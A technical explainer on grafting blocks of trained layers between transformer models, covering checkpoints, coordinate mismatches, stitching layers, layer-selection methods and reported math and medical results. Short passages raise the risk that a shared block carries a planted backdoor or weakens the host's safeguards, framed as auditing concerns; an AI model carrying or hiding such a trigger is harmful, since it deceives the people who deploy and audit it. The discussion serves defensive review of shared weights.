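# Grafting trained layers from one neural network into another: access to training data and the safety of shared checkpoints

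## What it means to graft a block of layers

Grafting means copying a block of neighbouring layers from one trained neural network into another. The copied layers hold part of what the first network learned, so someone who never saw its training data can use that part. Hobbyists and researchers have grafted layers to make models bigger, to move a skill such as mathematics between models, and to find out what the layers do. The practice matters for safety because a copied block might bring unwanted behaviour along with the skill, and inserting it might damage the receiving model's safeguards.

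Most recent grafts involve transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models.

### How a transformer passes information along

A transformer language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. The list goes through a series of layers, and a last step turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The list that one layer passes to the next is the *hidden state*, and its length is the *hidden dimension*. For example, the Korean telecommunications company KT reports in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) that its larger model has 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

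Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer that receives $h$ does this:

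$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{FeedForward}(h')$$

The hidden state at any depth is therefore the original list for the token plus everything that the layers so far have added.

This arrangement makes a run of layers easy to cut out. A layer's input and output have the same length, and in a standard transformer all layers share the same design and differ only in the values of their weights. Software can therefore remove, repeat or swap layers and the model will still run, though it may not work well. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made such changes to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and tested whether it still worked without retraining.

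The 32-layer version still performed fairly well when Sun and colleagues skipped a middle layer or swapped it with its neighbour, but skipping one of the earliest layers was catastrophic. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order lowered scores gradually, most steeply in mathematics and abstract reasoning. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing. Most likely, the middle layers share a format for the hidden state but do different work on it, while the first and last few layers have formats of their own. These results concern layers from a single model, and two models trained separately may use quite different formats even when every dimension matches.

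### What a checkpoint contains

People share trained models as checkpoints. *Loading models*, a manual page from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, defines an architecture as the skeleton of a model and a checkpoint as the weights for it. To load a model, the software reads a configuration file that gives details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, builds a network of that shape with random weights, and then replaces these with the trained weights. Each set of weights in a layer has a name that includes the layer's number. For example, `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight` is a feed-forward matrix in layer 0, the first layer. Copying a block can be as simple as copying every entry whose name includes the number of a layer in that block.

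A checkpoint saved partway through training usually holds more than the model's weights. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for such files, mentions optimizer states, the running statistics that a training program needs to resume. Running the model requires neither these states nor the training data, which the checkpoint does not include.

### Donor, host and the kinds of graft

The *donor* is the model from which a block comes, and the *host* is the model into which it goes. The *recipient* is the person or organisation that receives a block or a checkpoint, although some papers use that word for the host. In a *replacement*, the donor block takes the place of the host's own layers. In an *insertion*, the host keeps all its layers and gains extra ones. *Duplication* is the special case in which a model serves as its own donor. For a 12-layer host, with layers 0 to 11, and a block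 of layers 4–6, the routes look like this:

```
Replacement:  tokens → host 0–3 → donor 4–6 → host 7–11 → output   (12 layers)
Insertion:    tokens → host 0–3 → donor 4–6 → host 4–11 → output   (15 layers)
Duplication:  tokens → host 0–6 → host 4–6 again → host 7–11 → output   (15 layers)
```

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a clean example of replacement in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They copied all the weights in one span of layers from models trained for step-by-step reasoning into matching models trained to follow instructions. They left the rest of each host model unchanged and did no further training. Averaged over six hosts, accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points, though two hosts got slightly worse on one of the tests.

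Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, replaced the outer layers instead. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems and another on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the mathematics model's bottom and top layers with those of the language model, using a short program that goes through the named weights and keeps, replaces or averages each one. When both models come from the same base, the labels "donor" and "host" are partly arbitrary, since one could equally say that the language model received the middle layers of the mathematics model.

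*Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) describes insertion formally. A base model has layers $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and the builder adds $k$ new layers of the same type and hidden dimension. If a new layer $f'_i$ follows $f_i$, the hidden state passes through $f_i$ and then $f'_i$. The new layers usually start as copies of existing ones, so insertion often involves duplication. Each added layer makes the model bigger and increases the compute needed to run it.

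Reports differ on how much duplicating layers harms a model before any retraining. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) took two copies of a 32-layer model, cut the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked the rest into a model of $2 \times (32 - 8) = 48$ layers. The new model performed worse than the original but recovered quickly with more training. KT also went from 32 layers to 48, but repeated layers that barely changed the hidden state, and its scores changed little. They went from 51.94 to 52.05 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 14.48 to 12.89 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The choice of layers may explain the difference, though neither team tested the other's method. Both models improved mainly through further training, with KT's reaching 49.20 on GSM8K after another 100 billion tokens.

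Training can also prepare a model for repeated layers. The method in *UpLoop* (2026) deepens a network partway through training by keeping its first and last layers and putting three copies of the middle block between them. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that running a four-layer middle block more than once as much as doubled accuracy on one simple reasoning task for models grown in depth, but rarely helped an ordinary model. Duplication alone adds nothing learned from another model's data, so it is relevant here mainly as evidence of how much rearrangement a network can tolerate.

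*Enemray* (2026), a report on models for the Hassaniya variety of Arabic, uses "grafted" in a different sense, in which no layers move between models. Its "grafted checkpoint" is an instruction-tuned model to which the developers added the weight changes from training its base model on Hassaniya text.

### Averaging, adapters and distillation

Builders have other ways to pass on what a model has learned. These differ from grafting in what they copy, what they train and what data they need.

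| Method | Copied | Trained | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting | All weights of a block of layers | Nothing, or a short repair training after the graft | None for the copying; some text for any repair training |
| Averaging | All weights of two or more models with the same architecture, blended number by number | Nothing at the time of blending | None for the blending |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | The adapter, while the base model stays fixed | Task data to make the adapter; none to load it |
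| Distillation | Often no weights at all; a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" | The student | Text to run through the models, often a great deal |

Averaging, or "souping", combines whole models. Kim and colleagues averaged two instruction-tuned versions of SOLAR that scored 70.03 and 70.88 on a set of six tests, and the resulting model scored 71.11. Averaging changes every weight on which the two models differ, so what one model learned can interfere with what the other learned. Bandarkar and colleagues found that their layer swap beat averaging on mathematics in the target languages.

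The best-known adapter is LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows and the thin matrices' shorter side is 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than one percent of the almost 16.8 million in $W$.

Distillation takes the most work of these methods for whoever receives the skill, because a new model has to learn it. KT trimmed a large model's matrices to get a starting point for a smaller model, then trained the smaller model by distillation. In a trial at 1.8 billion weights, the trimmed and distilled model scored 42.49 on MMLU, against 26.92 for a model of the same size trained from scratch.

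### Use without the data

In *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)*, Al-Zuraiqi (2026) presents grafting as an answer to a privacy problem. For example, a hospital network that has trained a model on patient records may want to give a partner the skill without the records. The paper proposes training a block of three middle layers on the private data, saving it as a file, and letting the partner insert it into a host model. According to the paper, "donor checkpoints require no training data for deployment, unlike all PEFT methods". PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) is a family of methods that includes adapters.

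A grafted block of layers runs without the data it was trained on, but so do a finished LoRA adapter and a full checkpoint. Any release of weights lets people use a capability without the data, and this was true long before anyone grafted a layer. For example, KT released both of its Mi:dm 2.0 models under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, although its pre-training corpus is proprietary. Anyone can download the models and use their Korean-language abilities without access to the corpus.

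Grafting changes the size of the piece that builders reuse and the ways they can combine it. Al-Zuraiqi's blocks make up about 15 to 18 percent of their models, against 0.1 to 1.3 percent for the adapters in the comparison. An adapter fits the particular matrices it was trained for, while a block is a complete run of layers that a builder can try at other depths or in other hosts, with no guarantee that it will work there. Grafting still depends on data, because someone needed them to train the donor, and Al-Zuraiqi's procedure ends with a short round of repair training that needs at least some text. Being able to run a file without the private records does not settle whether its weights reveal them.

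### From research probe to building method

The technique began as a way to study image networks. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether separately trained networks capture the same visual information. They replaced the first layers of one network with those of another and called the results "Franken-CNNs", after the convolutional neural networks they used. To connect the two parts, they trained a *stitching layer*, a small map that converts one network's output into a form the other can use. Without it, the error rate was above 99 percent. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed this into a general test of whether good networks learn similar things, again using the stitched network as a measuring tool.

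Hobbyists then began building language models this way. In *Model Merge*, Rickard (2023) described "frankenmerges" as cheap trial and error, done mainly by "hackers, not researchers or big corporations", and listed Goliath 120B, which combines two existing models. Kim and colleagues published SOLAR the following month and noted that a community model had used the same stacking method at about the same time. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) describes the toolkit that made such work routine and credits it with thousands of merged models.

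The user writes a short recipe, and the software copies the layers. One such recipe on Hugging Face lists the same Mistral 7B model twice, with layer ranges 0–24 and 8–32, and specifies "passthrough", which copies layers without blending them. Each range excludes its upper number, so each contributes 24 layers and the result has 48, the same calculation as for SOLAR.

*Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents stitching both as a diagnostic and as a practical way to combine large vision models.

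### Perplexity

Many of these papers report results as *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms of those probabilities, and reverse the sign; perplexity is the exponential of the result:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

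A model that gives the right next token a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, and a model that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1. A lower perplexity means better predictions, but only on text similar to the test text. In Lee and colleagues' grafts, perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell by as much as 3.1 in one direction of grafting and rose by as much as 1.3 in the other, while results on mathematics improved on average. Low perplexity also doesn't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

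### What the maker, the recipient and an auditor need to know

Anyone making a graft has to find out whether the block fits the host, which layers to copy and where to put them, and how much repair training the result needs. They then have to work out what the host has lost and whether they have the right to share the result, given whose data and weights went into it.

A recipient of a block made by someone else needs to know whether the file is safe to open, whether the block does what its maker promises in the recipient's network as well as the maker's, and whether it contains a *backdoor*. A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted and that appears only under a chosen condition, which may never occur in ordinary use.

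An auditor judging someone else's graft cannot simply take the maker's word for any of this. The auditor has to check which models the layers came from, whether the weights match the stated origin, and whether a stranger could recover private text from the block. The auditor also has to find out whether anyone tested the host's safeguards again after the graft, or whether the safety results on file are from the model as it was before.

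## Checking whether a donor block fits the host

A donor block can work in a host only if its weight matrices have the right dimensions and the two models store information in the hidden state in the same way. A short program can check the dimensions in seconds. Ordinary loading software doesn't check how the models store information, and a graft still runs when they store it differently.

### Matching shapes

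Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, give a simple test for dimensions. They list the linear modules of both models, which are the weight matrices inside the attention and feed-forward parts. A donor module $S$ and a host module $T$ are compatible if

$$\text{name}(S) = \text{name}(T) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{shape}(W_S) = \text{shape}(W_T)$$

The builder then picks some of the compatible pairs and copies the donor's weights over the host's, with no training afterwards.

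The test leaves out embeddings, normalisation layers and the output head. Anyone who copies whole layers also copies the normalisation weights and must compare those separately. Because the names include layer numbers, the test compares the donor's layer 10 with the host's layer 10. To try a block at another depth, the builder must first renumber its entries.

Some differences don't show up in any matrix's dimensions. A query matrix with 4,096 outputs can be split into 32 attention heads of 128 numbers each or 64 heads of 64, and only the configuration file shows which. One of the pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested has context lengths of 4,096 and 128,000 tokens, yet the dimensions of every candidate matrix matched. It makes sense to compare the configuration files line by line as well.

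The two pairs were Phi-3-mini with its update, Phi-3.5-mini, and Google's Gemma 2 2B with its instruction-tuned version. Some transplants raised scores on a small mathematics test, but the models in each pair share a lineage, so the results are not evidence that equal shapes are enough for a transplant to work between unrelated models.

### Matching coordinates

Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers. The host writes them in the order (topic, tense), and the donor expects (tense, topic). The donor block has one job, which is to reverse the tense: it reads the first number, $t$, and adds $-2t$ to it. In the donor this works as intended:

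$$(-1,\ 5) \rightarrow (1,\ 5)$$

The host stores the same information as $(5, -1)$. The donor block takes the 5 for a tense and adds $-10$:

$$(5,\ -1) \rightarrow (-5,\ -1)$$

The tense has not changed and the topic is now reversed. The software reports no error, because both models use lists of length two. The remedy is to swap the numbers on the way into the block and swap them back on the way out:

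$$(5,\ -1) \rightarrow (-1,\ 5) \rightarrow (1,\ 5) \rightarrow (5,\ 1)$$

Real models have far more freedom than a choice of order. A model needn't give topic a slot of its own and could store it as a mixture of thousands of numbers. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, state this formally for transformers with RMSNorm, a common step that rescales the hidden state before each part of a layer reads it. Take any rotation matrix $G$ and replace every hidden state $h$ (written as a row) with $hG$. After the builder folds RMSNorm's trained scaling factors into the neighbouring matrices, rescaling and rotation can happen in either order:

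$$\text{RMSNorm}(hG) = \text{RMSNorm}(h)\,G$$

If we multiply every matrix that writes to the hidden state by a rotation $G$, and every matrix that reads it by the reverse rotation $G^\top$, the rotations cancel at each reading step and the model gives exactly the same outputs as before. Two models could therefore behave identically and have the same dimensions, yet be unable to exchange layers.

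Li and Shen list other changes of this kind, such as reordering the attention heads or the units inside a feed-forward part. These matter less for grafting whole layers, because the order stays consistent inside the copied layer, but they matter a great deal for copying single matrices, as Yoon and colleagues did. A feed-forward part has one matrix that produces its units and another that takes them as input. If only one of the two comes from an unrelated model, the order of the units won't match between them.

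### Why lineage usually decides the matter

Models of one lineage start with the same coordinates because they start with the same weights, and fine-tuning usually changes those weights only a little. Bandarkar and colleagues, for example, swapped layers between such models without translating between coordinates. *Model Merging* (2026) makes the related point that averaging two models is easiest when they share their starting weights and the first part of their training.

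Separately trained models start from different random numbers, and nothing makes them use the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, shows this with nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model with a hidden dimension of 512, each trained from a different random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into simpler features and rebuilds it from them, on one copy. It rebuilt another copy's hidden states worse than a constant guess would have. McCann then fitted one rotation matrix to a single batch of hidden states, and with that rotation the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own model. The rotations were as large as random ones.

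McCann's models are tiny, but work on larger ones provides supporting evidence. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that averaging independently trained networks typically ruins them, even when both are equally accurate. Li and Shen searched for rotations and reorderings that align two such models before blending them. For language models with 160 million weights, the blends predicted text almost as well as the originals, and for models with billions of weights the decline was small. This suggests that much of the incompatibility comes from differences in coordinates, and less from what the models have learned.

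Shared lineage still does not guarantee that a donor block will fit. McCann also reports rotations between checkpoints from a single training run, so two related models might no longer match if enough training separates them. Statistical tests on the weights can help establish lineage, but a builder who has both models can measure the match directly.

### What a different tokenizer adds

Two tokenizers may split the same sentence into different tokens. One model's fifth hidden state might then represent "unhappy" and the other's "happy". A grafted block would receive hidden states for pieces of text that were never tokens in its training. The mismatch also complicates learning a translation between the two models' hidden states, since the usual method compares them token by token.

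Resizing images is an easy way around this. Mai and colleagues gave one vision model images 336 pixels wide in patches of 14 and the other images 384 pixels wide in patches of 16, so both had 24 patches per side. Text can't be resized like this. McCann's Pythia models all share a tokenizer, as do the language models in the stitching and transplant experiments below, so it remains unclear how much worse the results would be with different tokenizers.

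### Training a stitching layer

A stitching layer does the job of the swap in the two-number example, except that it learns the translation from data. The simplest kind is linear:

$$S(h) = hP + b$$

The matrix $P$ can be rectangular, so a stitch can also connect models with different hidden dimensions. Most studies join the front of one model to the back of another, which leaves one seam. A donor block in the middle of a host has two seams and needs a stitch at each:

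```
host layers → stitch in → donor block → stitch out → host layers
```

With a hidden dimension of 4,096, each linear stitch has about 16.8 million numbers.

Builders freeze both models and train only the stitch. Mai and colleagues compared three ways to do this. *Layer feature matching* trains the stitch so that the translated hidden state closely matches the one the receiving layers would normally get. *Final feature matching* runs the translated state through the remaining layers and compares the results at the end. *Task-loss training* trains the stitch to produce correct answers on labelled examples.

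The choice of training method matters most when the seam is early. Mai and colleagues joined layer 2 of DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, to the later layers of SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. In satellite image classification, task-loss training alone reached 25.1 percent accuracy. Starting with layer feature matching raised this to 33.1 percent, and starting with final feature matching raised it to 51.7 percent. A tiny error at the seam could grow into a large one by the last layer, so the seam error is a poor predictor of whether a stitch works.

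None of this requires the donor's private training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained linear stitches in two passes over up to 92 million tokens of public web text. Mai and colleagues found that 1.1 million general images worked about as well as images from the task itself. For satellite photographs, accuracy was 53.8 percent with general images and 54.7 percent with task images in one direction, and 50.0 and 50.8 percent in the other.

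But feature matching requires the rest of the donor. Someone who receives only a file of three middle layers can't compute the hidden states those layers received in the donor. They would have to train the stitches on the whole graft's prediction errors, or ask the donor's maker for sample hidden states computed from public text.

### How well stitched models work

Mai and colleagues tried three stitch designs. The first was linear. The second was an MLP, a small two-layer network that can also learn curved relationships. The third was the front model's own layer at the seam, with a LoRA adapter trained inside it. The table gives accuracy on the satellite images, in percent.

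| Front → back | Seam at layer | Linear | MLP | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 2 | 26.1 | 51.7 | 49.1 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 14 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 61.7 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 22 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 67.3 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 2 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 14 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 65.3 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 22 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 65.0 |

The MLP did best in all of these cases, though a linear stitch came close at late seams. The original models scored only 46.7 and 53.5 with a simple classifier on top, far below the joined models, but most of that gap can be closed without joining them. When Mai and colleagues put the same kind of stitch inside a single model at layer 22 and trained it on the same images, DINOv2 reached 69.9 and SigLIP2 68.9. Joining the two models added only about two points to that.

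A weak front model also limits the result. With the older model CLIP in front and DINOv2 behind, accuracy at layer 22 was 64.0, well below what DINOv2 reached with a stitch of its own. A strong donor block probably can't recover information that the host's early layers have discarded.

*BridgeKV* (2026) offers a further hint about design, though it addresses a different problem. It translates the stored attention data of an 8-billion-weight Llama model for use by a 1-billion-weight one. Its best translator, a linear map plus a small nonlinear correction, scored 66.99 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, against 64.38 for a linear map alone and 64.83 for an MLP. The linear path keeps early training stable while the correction learns the rest.

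The results are weaker for language models. Chen and colleagues joined smaller and larger models from the same families, using a version of layer feature matching. The table shows their results converted to perplexity.

| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller → larger | Larger → smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 21.5 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 26.6 | 15.3 |

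The joined models could predict text, which would be impossible if the original models' hidden states had little in common. But none did better than the smaller model alone. Final feature matching might have narrowed the gap, but Chen and colleagues avoided training through the later layers because of the compute it would take.

In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) study where to put the seam between two stitched models. They attach a small classifier, or probe, to each layer of both models to predict the final answer from that layer's hidden state. They then measure how much the predictions on either side of a possible seam differ, and divide this by how much the next layer normally changes the prediction. A low score means the stitch has little to correct and the next layer can absorb some of the error. Among vision models, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy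 lost by stitching, compared with 0.42 for the plain distance between hidden states.

Sanyal and colleagues also joined the first layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the last layers of Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned each joined model for ten passes over 60 percent of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on the rest. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure how many words and word pairs an answer shares with a reference answer.

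| How the seam was chosen | Size of joined model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By counting layers | 1.6B | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| KLAS | 1.4B | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| By counting layers | 2.7B | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| KLAS | 2.6B | 0.645 | 0.379 |

KLAS chose better places to join the models, even with slightly smaller models. But Sanyal and colleagues give no scores for the original 1B and 3B models, so the experiment doesn't show that joining them was worthwhile. The two models also come from the same family, and a pair from different developers would be a harder test.

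### Transplants that failed

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) tried grafts without a stitching layer. Parra trained GPT-2 models of identical shape on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code, all with one shared tokenizer. Parra measured success by how well a model's hidden states predict the brain activity of people reading sentences. The story model had a correlation of 0.114 with the brain data at the layer where Parra took the readings.

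When Parra replaced all twelve layers of a code model with the story model's layers, the correlation was near 0.07 for three of the code models and −0.01 for the assembly model. When Parra also copied the story model's embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers, four story layers were enough to reach 0.114 in every code model. The story layers therefore depended on their own embeddings, even though the models had the same shapes and tokenizer.

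The success with four layers does not prove that the code model's later layers could use the story information. Parra fits a new linear map from hidden states to brain data each time, and such a map can find information in any coordinates, so the later layers may have only passed the information along.

Parra also transplanted single layers, and almost none of these transplants changed the result. Parra warns that this "cannot show that single blocks carry nothing", because a transplanted layer has to work in unfamiliar coordinates. Without a stitch, a failed transplant doesn't show whether the layer lacks the information or the host can't use it.

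Another approach is to translate the weights instead of the hidden states. The forum post *Capability Is Not in the Weights* describes 17 attempts to project feed-forward weights from larger models into a separately built model with 458 million weights. All of them made the host worse. According to the post, this happened because the host's output head had learned to use only the outputs of the host's own layers, but the post gives no scores and is weak evidence for any particular cause. Its title also overstates the result, since copying weights between models of one lineage has transferred abilities.

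*Wiring Beats Blending* (Yenugula, 2026) gives a better-supported explanation. It compares two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 410 million weights, trained separately on the same data. A linear map from the larger model's hidden states accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the smaller model's hidden states. A map between their weights accounted for at most about 30 percent, even when it was fitted directly to the target weights.

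Yenugula then projected the larger model's weights into the smaller shape, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 181,242. A model that gives every token equal probability scores about 50,000, so this one was giving high probability to wrong tokens. The projection had mixed numbers that a layer must keep separate, such as those belonging to different attention heads. Resetting the normalisation layers brought perplexity down to 12,323, but after training on 30 million tokens it was still 1,054.5. A model made by selecting whole units from the larger one, without mixing them, reached 355.8 with the same training. A stitch between layers avoids this damage because it leaves the donor's weights unchanged.

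### A sequence of checks

1. Compare the configuration files and tokenizers. A wrong number of heads or a different position setting may cause no error message, only poor text, sometimes only in long documents.
2. Compare the names and shapes of all weights in the block, including normalisation. A wrong shape usually stops the program. A wrong name can be harder to spot, because some loaders leave random weights in place and print only a warning.
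3. Copy one of the host's own blocks out and back in. The outputs should be identical to the last digit, as they were when Yenugula rebuilt a model from its own extracted weights. Any difference points to a fault in the copying program.
4. Run the same ordinary text through both models and compare the hidden states at each seam, first directly, then after fitting a rotation, then after fitting a general linear map. Test each fit on text that it has not seen. A good direct match suggests that the block may work as it is. If the match appears only after fitting, the graft needs stitches. If no map works, the two models probably represent different things at those depths, and another seam may do better.
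5. Insert the block and measure perplexity before any training. A value near or above the size of the vocabulary suggests mismatched coordinates or a loading fault. A modest rise is more likely to be something that repair training can fix.
6. If the graft uses stitches, train the same stitches around the host's own block for comparison. If both versions improve equally, the gain came from the extra training and the donor block added nothing measurable.

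## Choosing which layers to copy and where to put them

A 32-layer host has 26 possible positions for a block of seven layers, and nearby positions can give very different results. In one test by Lee and colleagues, copying layers 22–28 from a reasoning model raised the host's score on 87 mathematics problems from about 35 correct answers to 45, while copying layers 24–30 from the same donor lowered it to 12. Both blocks had the right shapes and lineage, so a builder could not have chosen between them by checking those properties.

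Most researchers put a block back at the depth it came from, so they only have to choose where the block starts and how long it is. If the block was trained separately, they also have to choose where to insert it.

### Finding a span from activations

Lee and colleagues used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights: three sizes of Ministral, two of Qwen and one of Llama. Each set has a base model, an instruction-tuned version (the host) and a reasoning-trained version (the donor). The aim was to find the layers whose relationship to the rest of the network had changed most between the base model and the donor. The method comes from brain imaging, where researchers arrange regions of the cortex by how similarly they connect to other regions. It has five steps:

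1. Run 87 mathematics problems through the base model and the donor, and record the activations at 11 points in every layer. A 32-layer model has 352 such points.
2. Measure how similar each pair of points is. For a point $u$, let $H_u$ hold the activations, one row per token, with the average row subtracted. The table $K_u = H_u H_u^\top$ shows how alike any two tokens are at that point, and two points count as similar if their tables are similar:

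$$\text{CKA}(u,v) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_u K_v)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_u K_u)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_v K_v)}}$$

3. Keep the strongest tenth of the similarities for each point, and use them to compute $W_{uv}$, a score for how similarly two points relate to the rest of the model. Then imagine a walker who moves between points at random, going from $u$ to $v$ with probability $P_{uv} = W_{uv} / \sum_{w} W_{uw}$. A *diffusion map* gives each point a coordinate so that points between which the walker moves easily get similar values. The coordinates come from the eigenvector of $P$ with the second-largest eigenvalue, because the one with the largest has the same value everywhere.
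4. Rotate the donor's map to line up with the base model's, average the coordinates within each layer, and take the difference between the two models.
5. Smooth the differences over three layers, and choose the longest run of layers in which they stay above 70 percent of their peak.

Rotating a model's coordinates at any point leaves $K_u$ unchanged, so it does not affect centred kernel alignment (CKA).

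Choosing blocks centred on the largest weight change in training is simpler than using the activation measure, but it made grafts that were worse by 7.1 percentage points on average. Weight changes were spread across all layers, and their rank correlation with the activation measure had a median of −0.014.

The activation method still requires a good deal of judgement because the layers it selects can depend on the cutoff. At the 70 percent cutoff, it selected 15 of the Llama model's 32 layers, so Lee and colleagues raised the cutoff to 85 percent for that model and got layers 15–22. The Llama span shrinks from 28 layers to 5 as the cutoff rises from 60 to 90 percent. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, raising the cutoff from 75 to 80 percent moves the span from layers 12–17 to layers 4–7. The cutoff hardly matters for the two models with 14 billion weights.

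The choice of input text also matters. The models could often solve the 87 problems, which Lee and colleagues call MATH-87. Spans chosen with harder problems, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), did worse, even on AIME. Those spans beat the average of three random blocks in three of six models for the 2024 exam and in one of six for 2025. Wikipedia text and random words also generally led to smaller gains.

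### What the reasoning grafts gained and lost

The grafts by Lee and colleagues raised scores by an average of 3.2 points on MATH-87 (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 5.6), 4.2 on AIME 2024 (1.8 to 6.6) and 5.1 on AIME 2025 (1.2 to 9.1). These intervals cover only the variation between three rounds of answers to the same problems. They don't include the uncertainty from having so few problems, with only 30 in each AIME set.

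Two hosts got worse, both on AIME 2024. Llama 8B fell from 5.0 to 3.1 percent and Ministral 14B from 48.1 to 47.5 percent. Each percentage is based on 360 responses, so Llama gave seven fewer correct responses and Ministral two fewer. The Ministral loss is too small to be meaningful, and Llama could hardly solve these problems even before the graft.

The position of the block made a clear difference. Blocks of the same length that did not overlap the chosen span lowered accuracy on average. The chosen span also beat a block from the exact middle of the model in 13 of 15 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, which is good evidence that the method does more than find the middle.

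Average accuracy can hide damage, because new correct answers may offset those the graft broke. Lee and colleagues therefore tracked each problem separately. With the chosen spans, hosts still solved 91.9 percent of the problems they had solved before, and they solved 18.1 percent of those they had previously failed. With non-overlapping blocks, the figures were 82.2 and 10.0 percent.

MATH-87 comes from a set of 500 problems. The other 413 played no part in choosing the span, so they could serve as a held-out test. The table gives percent accuracy on those 413 problems, from a single round of answers. Layer numbers start at 0.

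| Host | Layers copied | Host alone | With graft | Whole donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 85.5 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 93.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 50.1 | 53.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 90.6 |

Five of the six hosts improved. The average gain was 1.8 points, compared with 4.6 points on the 87 selection problems in the same round. Some of that difference may be chance, since 87 problems is a small sample and two hosts account for most of the 4.6-point gain. Even so, 1.8 points is the better estimate of what a builder would gain on new problems of this kind.

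The last column shows that the graft carried over little of a strong donor's ability. The Llama donor scored 36 points above its host, and the graft closed about a tenth of that gap. For mathematics alone, the whole donor is the better choice. A graft makes more sense when the host has abilities worth keeping, or when neither model is clearly better. In Ministral 3B and 8B, the grafted model beat both of the models it came from.

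Part of the gain might come from longer answers, since the grafted models tended to write more. To test this, Lee and colleagues made five ungrafted hosts continue by adding "Wait" whenever they stopped early. On MATH-87, this worked slightly better than the graft for two of the five hosts. On both AIME sets, the graft did better for four of the five, so length does not explain the gains on harder problems.

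An earlier checkpoint can be a better donor than a later one. Lee and colleagues copied layers 8–14 from eight checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, a model with published training stages, into its base model. On MATH-87, the gain peaked at 14.6 points with the checkpoint from step 20,000 and fell to 8.0 by the end of that training stage. Results varied widely between rounds, so the exact peak is uncertain, but trying a few checkpoints takes little effort.

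### A medical donor

The same method also worked on UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with further training on medicine. Lee and colleagues used 87 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, to select its layers 13–18. Copying those layers into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised its accuracy on the full test of 1,273 questions from 63.2 to 69.6 percent. The full test included the 87 questions used for selection, but they make up only 7 percent of it.

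Lee and colleagues also tried the reverse, putting the ordinary model's layers 13–18 into the medical model. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 73.0 to 73.8 percent. The medical model did not need its own layers 13–18, even though they had helped the ordinary model a great deal. Removing a span from the donor is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is worth copying.

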